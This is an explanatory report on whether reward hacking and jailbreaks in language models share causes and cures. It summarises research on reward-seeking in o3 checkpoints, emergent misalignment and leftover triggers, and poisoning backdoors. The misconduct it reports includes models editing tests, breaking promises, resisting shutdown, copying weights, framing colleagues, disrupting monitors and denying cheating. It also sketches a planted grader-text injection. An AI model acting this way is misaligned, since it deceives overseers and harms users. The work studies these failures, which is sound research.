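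A model might use list comprehensions in 80% of its answers when it believes the grader rewards them, and in 30% when it believes users want them but the grader rewards loops. Its gap would be 50 points. A model that ignores both the grader and the users would have a gap near zero, and one that follows the users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

The method includes a second party because an earlier version without one gave misleading results. In that version, the researchers gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents about a fictional EU law requiring list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed the law and switched to list comprehensions.

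To check the new version, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party each copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy rather than to the method.

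#### What happened during o3's training

The researchers then measured four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on others.

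These tests concerned only coding style, but another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
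|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second, and at the late checkpoint they were about 68 times as high. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had trained on any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. That is worrying in a different way, because honesty that depends on this belief could disappear with it.

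Training that taught models to hack also raised the grader gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to change the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap for list comprehensions was higher in the versions that had learned to hack than in the originals, rising from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files, so a narrow habit of changing them would not explain the increase.

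The rise across checkpoints comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training method many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model might mean only that training on the documents hadn't worked. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released might behave differently.

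#### Stray text about a grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case where the information about the grader came from the prompt itself. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but apparently stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

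The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, but the behaviour wasn't rare. According to the full paper, two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

An attacker might be able to exploit this by adding text about a grader that rewards harmful answers. The study did not test this. Its request for an odd number was harmless, and the checkpoint had no refusal training to get around. A finished model may have learned that graders reward refusals, so reward-seeking could make it refuse more firmly. It may also distrust text about a grader, as GPT-5.5 did. A direct test would give early and late checkpoints with identical refusal training the same harmful requests, with and without a description of a grader.

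The odd-number case is closer to a prompt injection than to a jailbreak, because the stray text worked against the user. An attacker might try the same thing on the coding assistant by adding a line to a software library's instruction file, claiming that an automatic grader gives full marks to code that stores passwords unprotected.

### From harmless cheating to other misconduct

Researchers have also asked whether a model that learns to cheat on small tasks goes beyond seeking reward and starts to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores. The question grew out of a surprising result in which GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is usually called emergent misalignment.

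*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, tested whether harmless cheating has the same effect. Its dataset contains 1,073 short conversations across 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each one, a user requests something and explains how they will judge it, and the assistant games that test. For example, if the user says they will check an email for polite phrases, the assistant writes a poor email stuffed with them. The researchers filtered out conversations in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice, because these could cause broader misconduct by themselves. They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models to imitate the remaining answers, and trained control models on conversations without the cheating.

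The cheating carried over to new situations. The trained models tended to choose graders likely to overlook poor work, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they often produced ones that always gave the top score. In a chess game that could be won by tampering with the software, a trained model tried to tamper 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved where no score was involved. It wrote fantasies about a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

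A model trained on examples of reward hacking generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it more often tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. Training on the coding examples without the others did not produce the broader misconduct. The models learned by imitation rather than from rewards, and their tasks were much easier than those that models hack in practice.

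It is also unclear whether the models learned to get a high score or to do whatever the user's criteria mention. The data fit both equally well, because the assistant did what the criteria mentioned in every example. On some questions, the trained models were more likely than the original ones to behave in a way that would have lost them points.

OpenAI's experiments found a narrower effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding answers that changed, skipped or hardcoded the tests, and compared it with a version trained on answers that didn't try to hack them. They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. Its control was trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader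 and almost never tried to hack.

All these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which used 44 questions to check for malicious intent or illegal or unethical advice. But both hacking models were more likely than their controls to confidently answer questions that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that blocked a goal. GPT-4o, but not o3-mini, also invented more answers about events after its training data ended.

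In o3-mini, the unsupported confident answers became more common as the hacking model trained and less common in the control. The two models shared a starting point and a range of tasks, so this is good evidence that the weak grader caused the difference. Coding hacks therefore made these models more deceptive, but not malicious in the way Taylor and colleagues saw in GPT-4.1.

#### Attempts to reproduce the effect with reinforcement learning

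Anthropic reported a stronger effect in 2025. Models that had learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious actors. This cooperation is the closest link to jailbreaks, because a model inclined to help a malicious user would need less persuading. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because they didn't have Claude's weights or the training environments.

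*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes a reproduction with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained four Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems with three known loopholes. In one version, the system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the model had first been trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the loopholes closed.

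All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes, at most of the settings the researchers tried. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The rates of misconduct in the Olmo models then varied a great deal between tests and between runs:

| Model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
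|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the overall increase came from the test in which the model could frame a colleague. The 32B model clearly misbehaved more than its control, but the comparison is less clear for the 7B model because its control had also drifted towards misconduct. The documents may also have contributed to the misconduct, since they raised it in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning.

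Three months later, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider variety of coding tasks, and the models found the hacks on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using a hack. It also learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models also showed reward-seeking behavior more often on some tasks they hadn't been trained on.

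Yet they showed almost no broader misconduct. Scores stayed at about zero on all but one of the six tests from Anthropic's study, and Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed that one even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke broader misconduct by adding a stern warning to the training prompt, so that the model had to disobey to hack. The hacking soon returned, but the broader misconduct still didn't appear.

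The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about hacking may lead a model to associate hacking with a malicious character, but they concede that their training may have been too weak or too concentrated on software. The more dependable finding is that hacking on some tasks makes a model more likely to hack on similar ones. Whether it also makes the model generally malicious seems to depend on details of training that nobody has yet identified.

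### Repairs that leave a trigger

A developer who finds broad misconduct will probably try to train it away and then test the model again. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a model can pass that test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original training data. They examined three repairs: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which permits or requests the bad behaviour during training.

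When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when a system prompt asked for answers written as Python strings, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The formatting instruction was harmless, and the questions had nothing to do with programming.

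A topic can have the same effect as a format. In another mixture, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction. This was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, and a developer who tested only ordinary questions would probably miss the remaining misalignment.

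Inoculation left the least predictable triggers. One dataset contained 90 question-and-answer pairs in which the question included a distinctive formatting instruction and the answer matched Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in that format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this largely suppressed the persona when the prompt was absent. Restoring the prompt brought the persona back almost every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back at a substantial rate. A differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so these figures don't show what a developer should usually expect.

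Inoculation may be safer in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and usually writes out its reasoning. The researchers approximated both conditions in models trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

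Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training examples by changing how it behaves either everywhere or only when a prompt contains certain cues. A repair may undo the general change and leave the specific one in place. The cues alone don't explain the misconduct, because similar harmless cues had almost no effect on the original models or on models trained on secure code.

These were small experiments with imitation learning, and most of the bad examples were not reward hacks. Anthropic's 2025 study provides more direct evidence. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat conversations removed the hacking models' misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

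A leftover trigger resembles a jailbreak in that rewording a request changes how the model behaves, but a user can set one off by accident. A programmer could do so just by asking for an answer in a certain format. An attacker who guessed what the bad training data looked like might set one off deliberately, although these experiments didn't measure whether that would make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

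Ordinary tests can miss such a trigger. If 1% of prompts contain the cue and 22% of those lead to a bad answer, the overall rate is 0.22%, and a test of 100 typical prompts has about an 80% chance of finding no bad answers. After retraining the coding assistant, the developer should therefore also ask the safety questions inside prompts that look like the old practice tasks, with a folder of code and a set of tests.

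### Triggers that an attacker plants

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can create a trigger deliberately. Researchers call the result a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed how this could work through the human comparisons that train a reward model. In their scenario, one of the people comparing answers maliciously adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the word is present and safe answers otherwise.

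The attacker has in effect put a flaw in the grader, and reinforcement learning trains the model to exploit it, just as it did with test editing. After release, the attacker can add the word to a harmful request instead of searching for a prompt that works. The model refuses normally when the word is absent, so a developer who doesn't know the word is unlikely to discover the problem by testing.

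The reward model was easy to corrupt. When 0.5% of the comparisons were poisoned, its accuracy at picking the safer answer when the word was present fell from 75% to 44%. The assistant itself was much harder to corrupt. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the comparisons for the trigger to survive both stages. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes the answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer controls the answers or the scores.

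Poisoning 5% of a large dataset would take an enormous amount of material, but later work suggests that percentages are the wrong way to measure the threat. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%, which in the same dataset would be about 155,000 documents of that length.

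That trigger only made the models write gibberish, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could plant a jailbreak. For harmful requests, Souly and colleagues poisoned a later stage of training, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was learning to refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

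Other evidence on whether planted triggers survive later training is mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes experiments that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four different aims. Three of the planted behaviours measurably outlasted later training, but the jailbreak trigger did not persist as strongly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made the model give harmful answers to over 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. Later training on clean preference comparisons deactivated this trigger. The TrojAI report also describes triggers that resisted several kinds of safety training, including training on attacks. A final round of clean training may therefore help, but a developer can't rely on it to remove an undetected trigger.

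The coding practice stage is also vulnerable to poisoning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports using a small amount of poisoned data to plant a jailbreak trigger during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The poisoned examples reward harmful answers and penalise refusals, so each training step strengthens the harmful behaviour.

The danger depends partly on who can add to or alter the training data. Anyone can publish web pages that may end up in a pretraining dataset, but poisoning refusal examples or practice tasks usually requires access to the developer or one of its suppliers. A company that trains on live use, as Cursor does, may be more exposed because its users supply some of the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text could plant an action that survives all of an agent's training and runs in the agent's working environment.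 The closest earlier studies had looked only at what chatbots write. A planted action is more serious than planted text for the coding assistant, which can run commands on a programmer's computer.

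## Whether progress on one failure brings progress on the other

A poisoned reward model can train a jailbreak into a model, so one flaw in training can link the two failures. But fixing one failure may not fix the other. One version of the coding assistant could refuse every request for malware, however a user words it, yet change the expected answer in the test file when it can't fix the leap-year bug. Another version could report the bugs it can't fix and never tamper with tests, but still write ransomware when a user tells it the story about a security course.

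Neither version is contradictory, because the two failures occur on different prompts. Refusing malware constrains the policy π(y | x) when x is a request for malware, but not when x is a folder of code with a failing test. A fix for one failure can carry over to the other only because the same weights handle both sets of prompts, and whether it does is an empirical question.

A fix for one failure can help with the other only if it changes the model's weights. If the developer adds a safeguard classifier that blocks malware, fewer jailbreaks succeed, but the weights stay the same, so the assistant is just as likely to try to edit tests. Locking a customer's test files stops those edits but doesn't make the assistant's refusals harder to bypass.

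Progress on reward hacking can even make jailbreaks a little more harmful. If an attacker jailbreaks an assistant that fakes its results, the attacker might get a program that encrypts nothing. An assistant trained out of faking results would give the same attacker a program that works.

### Training in one fault at a time

The nearest real counterparts to these two versions come from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the study that discovered the phenomenon. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding answers containing security holes that the assistant didn't mention. They fine-tuned other copies on mostly ordinary conversations, plus a small share in which the assistant complied with harmful requests.

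The copies trained to comply accepted far more harmful requests on a standard test, but they rarely misbehaved unless asked. The copies trained on insecure code still refused most of the harmful requests, yet they gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected open-ended questions that asked for nothing harmful. So losing refusals and misbehaving unprompted can each happen largely without the other.

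Neither kind of copy exactly matches the failures discussed here. Fine-tuning a model to comply changes its weights, whereas a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Insecure code is related to reward hacking, since in both cases the assistant hands over work that looks better than it is. But the copies learned to write insecure code by imitation, without a grader rewarding it. Training on harmless reward hacks has also led to misconduct, though generally less of it. The comparison also covers how the two faults are caused, not how they are fixed, and faults that can appear separately might still respond to the same treatment.

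As a control, Betley and colleagues trained further copies of the model on the same kind of insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These copies did not show the broad misconduct. The models apparently learned from the purpose behind the code as well as from the code itself, which affects what such a treatment would have to do.

### Do jailbreak scores predict exploitation?

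If resistance to jailbreaks reflected some general soundness in a model, it should predict how the model behaves when training later offers it a reward for doing harm. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, provide a direct test. They took 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families, and trained each one in three simulated settings:

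- In Therapy Talk, a life-coach chatbot talks to users with continuing problems such as substance abuse.
- In Action Advice, a general chatbot advises users who are thinking of doing something harmful for the first time.
- In Political Question-Answer, users ask the chatbot for its views on political topics.

The proxy reward in all three was a language model's prediction of how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward bad advice or flattery. The rest preferred answers closer to what the researchers wanted. In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot answers "you'd be a fool not to try". It gives much more sensible advice to a stressed new parent who asks about smoking.

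The chatbot had to work out which kind of user it was talking to. In Therapy Talk, its prompt described gameable users as insecure and easily persuaded. In the other two settings, its only clue was how users wrote, for example whether they begged for approval.

#### How the study measured harm

Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation, or HEX. In the two advice settings this meant how far the answer encouraged the harmful behaviour, and in the political one how far it echoed the user's ideology. At training step t,

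HEX gap(t) = average HEX for gameable users − average HEX for other users.

If a model scores 6 with gameable users and 2 with the others, its gap is 4. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the researchers took the largest gap after smoothing. They ran every model three times in every setting. They also rated 150 answers by hand, and GPT-4.1-mini's ranking agreed with theirs about as well as they agreed with one another. A model that gave equally harmful advice to everybody would have a gap of zero, so the measure would not detect that harm.

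Eshuijs and colleagues compared the models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Setting | HEX gap and model size | HEX gap and jailbreak benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.09 |
| Action Advice | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Political Question-Answer | 0.72 | 0.21 |

#### Why the effect of size reversed

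Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two settings. This is odd because Therapy Talk and Action Advice are so similar, and the researchers investigated by changing Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater exploitation. Describing the user as vulnerable shifted the result a little further, though not reliably. The pattern came close to the one in Therapy Talk only when the researchers also removed the differences in writing style.

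Their explanation is that larger models are better at noticing cues of every kind. These models respond more carefully to explicit signs that someone is vulnerable, but they also pick up more quickly on hints that someone wants flattery. Greater ability can therefore make the same kind of model safer in one setting and more harmful in another.

#### What the low correlations rule out

The jailbreak column averages three benchmarks that cover human-written prompts and two kinds of automated attack. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, so the average seems to measure something consistent, but it hardly predicted exploitation. This is a little surprising, since encouraging somebody to start smoking is much closer to what refusal training covers than editing a test file is.

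But 11 models is a small sample. With 11 pairs of scores, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study this small would detect it only about a third of the time. The observed correlation of 0.21 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.45 to 0.72. The results are therefore evidence against a very strong link but are consistent with a moderate one.

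The choice of benchmarks also held the correlations down. The researchers used benchmarks that earlier work had found to be only weakly related to general capability. Exploitation in Action Advice followed capability very closely, with a correlation of 0.90. A score entirely unrelated to capability could then correlate with exploitation by at most

√(1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.44,

which would not be significant with 11 models. A better test would compare many models of similar capability.

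Of the other benchmarks, the researchers single out only a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's stated opinion, as a useful predictor. Its correlation with exploitation had an absolute value of 0.87 in Action Advice and 0.57 in the political setting, but only the Action Advice result was significant. Flattering the user was the exploit in the political setting and close to it in Action Advice, so the benchmark tested nearly the same behaviour that training later rewarded. Developers who want to predict whether a model will edit tests should therefore probably measure that behaviour directly.

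#### Signs that refusal training still helps

One of the study's experiments, however, suggests that safety training can also reduce reward hacking. Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no chat or safety training, in Therapy Talk. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. The researchers credit safety training. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already writes, so a model that almost never encourages drug use is unlikely to learn to do so. They warn that methods that train a model on answers from elsewhere may lack this protection. That fits *Countdown-Code*, where imitating a small number of another model's cheats led some models to hack later.

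The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, because chat models differ from base models in many other ways, and it covers only two models in one setting. The protection can also fail later in training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of its training, then overtook the two smaller Qwen models. The researchers couldn't have spotted this at the start, because the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had a gap of zero then.

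Refusal training may protect a model against some flawed rewards, even if its score on a jailbreak test does not measure how much. The protection should matter most when the exploit is something the model has learned to refuse. Changing the expected answer in a code test from two to one is a routine programming edit, so refusal training gives a model little reason to avoid it.

Training on the flawed reward may in turn weaken refusals. In all three settings, answers containing refusals or cautious phrases tended to earn less reward from gameable users. The jailbreak scores date from before this training, so they can't show whether it made the models easier to jailbreak. The models could still earn reward in safer ways. Asking the user a question tended to raise the reward in the two advice settings, and harmfulness by itself accounted for only about 5% of the variation in reward in Therapy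 Talk, compared with 65% in the political setting.

### Current models on both tests

The models in that study are small and old. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and organises red-teaming competitions, began publishing scores for recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. It also gives a hack rate for agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Since these are finished models, their hacking is task gaming in the sense used here, whatever first caused it.

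| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

All three measures put the models in the same order, but a rank correlation from three models would mean very little. If jailbreaks and hacking were unrelated, three models would still line up in the same order one time in six. Two of the three models also come from the same company, and their hack rates differ by far less than the uncertainty in such figures. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a hack rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

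The percentages also measure different kinds of risk. A hack rate of 0.8% means that about one run in 125 contains a hack. A jailbreak rate of 1.4% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and an attacker can keep trying. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found the chemical and biological safeguards weaker under sustained pressure.

The hacking test also covers behavior other than fooling a grader. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and didn't report it. The causes of this behavior may have little in common with the causes of editing a test.

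Hack rates for other developers' models fit the same broad pattern. Faisal gives these figures from the tracker:

| Models | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest hack rates. They also made the two models that withstood FAR.AI's fixed jailbreaks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. This overlap suggests that progress on the two failures may be linked, although the comparisons used different model versions, and with four developers in FAR.AI's test, the same pair would come out on top by chance one time in six.

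Other tests produce a different order. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. This difference would be hard to explain if safety were a single quality that a model has more or less of.

#### How a developer's effort could link the scores

Even if models that resist jailbreaks better also reward hack less, and this holds across dozens of models, the pattern could come from differences between companies. A developer with more money and more caution can pay people to attack the model, check its graders for loopholes, and hold back a release that does badly on either count. Both scores would then improve, but through separate work.

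Four invented models show how misleading the overall pattern can be.

| Developer | Model | Jailbreak success | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | A | 1% | 5% |
| Careful | B | 2% | 3% |
| Careless | C | 8% | 40% |
| Careless | D | 10% | 30% |

Across all four models, the rank correlation between the jailbreak rate and the reward hacking rate is 0.6. Yet within each company, the model that resists jailbreaks better hacks more. The within-company comparisons therefore suggest that a fix for jailbreaks would increase hacking, although the overall correlation alone might suggest that it would reduce it.

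Jailbreak scores can also depend on parts of the system that have no effect on reward hacking. In the ranking by Artificial Analysis, for example, a proprietary model's refusal may come from a classifier. A company that buys more computing power for its classifiers gets a better jailbreak score without changing the model's weights.

Excessive caution is another possible cause of progress on both failures. A model that refuses anything doubtful gives less forbidden help, and if it also gives up on hard tasks, it has no chance to cheat on them. It would do well on both tests without being very useful. To guard against this in jailbreak testing, Artificial Analysis combines a model's refusals of harmful requests with its willingness to answer harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. A reward hacking test could similarly count the tasks a model completes honestly.

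Comparing successive versions from one company removes some of these differences. Claude Opus's hack rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions 5 and 5.5, and it would help to know whether its resistance to jailbreaks also changed. But a developer usually changes many things between versions. The cleanest test would start with two copies of one checkpoint, repair only the graders used to train the first and only the refusals of the second, and then measure both reward hacking and jailbreak resistance in each.

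### The case for a common cure

The best argument that one repair could work on both failures starts from the observation that in each, the model has learned a stand-in for what the developers wanted. It learns to make the tests pass instead of repairing the software, or to decline requests that look a certain way instead of protecting people from malware. The stand-in works on familiar cases but fails on unfamiliar ones. Developers can never finish patching those cases one at a time, because there is always another exploit or wording.

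A model that understood and shared the intent behind its rules would need far fewer patches, because that one lesson would help prevent both failures, including in many cases the developers never thought of. It would recognize that the leap-year test checks the count of days, so changing the expected answer defeats the test's purpose even if no rule mentions test files. It would also recognize that the rule against ransomware protects the people whose files would be locked, so an instruction to avoid the usual words of refusal doesn't make writing ransomware acceptable.

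Three earlier results fit this argument. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, adding a sentence that stated whether a test or its specification took priority stopped all the cheating, so those models mostly did what people wanted once they knew what it was. Telling a chatbot that it was a therapist made larger models more careful with vulnerable users. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, giving a legitimate purpose for the insecure code prevented the broader harm. These results suggest that models can use information about purpose, but none produced a model that applies it everywhere.

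#### Understanding without sharing

Understanding what developers intend is much easier than sharing their intentions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that the activity was out of scope and unethical, and many took part anyway. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A false denial might be a mistake about what happened, or it might mean that the model knew the cheating was unwelcome. A model that understands its developers' intentions without sharing them would be better at finding exploits that the developers overlook.

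If Baum is right that the usual training favours treating safety rules as obstacles, that training may push models towards this condition. A model trained this way could still explain the rules well in conversation but fail to apply them during a task.

The same pressure can affect how a model reasons. Baum concludes that reward can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. GRPO, for example, could have this effect because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt. If the assistant convinces itself that it may edit the test file, then edits it and scores 1, both the excuse and the edit become more probable. A developer who reads the reasoning afterwards might mistake the excuse for an honest misunderstanding.

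None of this rules out the cure, but it does mean that the order of training matters. A model that already shared the developers' intent would rarely try a hack, so training would have few hacks to reinforce. Safety training seems to have protected some chatbots in Therapy Talk this way. But relying on this protection is risky, because a hack that starts out rare can still spread if it earns more reward than honest work, as happened with the Qwen model that resisted hacking for only the first half of its training. The developer would therefore have to keep repairing graders even after the cure appeared to have worked. Baum sets a reasonable standard for any method, which is that more training should make a model safer.

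#### What good intentions can't detect

If somebody did build a model that sincerely wanted nobody to lose their files, it would resist any jailbreak that relies on a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, because it would know the request was harmful and would care more about that than about following the instruction. An attacker could still fool it by lying.

A real teacher and an attacker can send exactly the same prompt asking for an exercise on encrypting whatever a folder search finds. The same model is equally likely to help either of them, and no improvement in its values can make it treat them differently.

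The best it can do is weigh the odds. Let q be the chance, judging by everything in the prompt, that the user is an attacker. Let B be the benefit of helping an honest user and C the harm of helping an attacker. A model that cared about both would help if

(1 − q) × B > q × C, which means q < B/(B + C).

If the harm is 500 times the benefit, the model should help whenever q is below about 0.2%. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for this exercise is an attacker. Then q is 0.1%, so the model helps everyone. Out of 10,000 requests, it helps 9,990 honest users and ten attackers, and helping those ten is not a mistake under this rule. If the harm were a million times the benefit, as it might be for a weapon, the same calculation would have the model refuse all 10,000.

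An attacker therefore tries to look like an ordinary teacher, which lowers q. They can also split the work between several accounts so that no single conversation raises suspicion. Better judgment helps with clumsy stories, but the information needed to expose a good one lies outside the prompt. The developer has to get it by other means, for instance by checking who the user is or comparing what several accounts have asked for.

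Reward hacking seldom involves this kind of deception. When the assistant edits the leap-year test, nobody has lied to it about what the programmer wants. A model that shared its developers' intent would therefore probably stop most of its own cheating, but the company serving it would still need account checks for users who lie.
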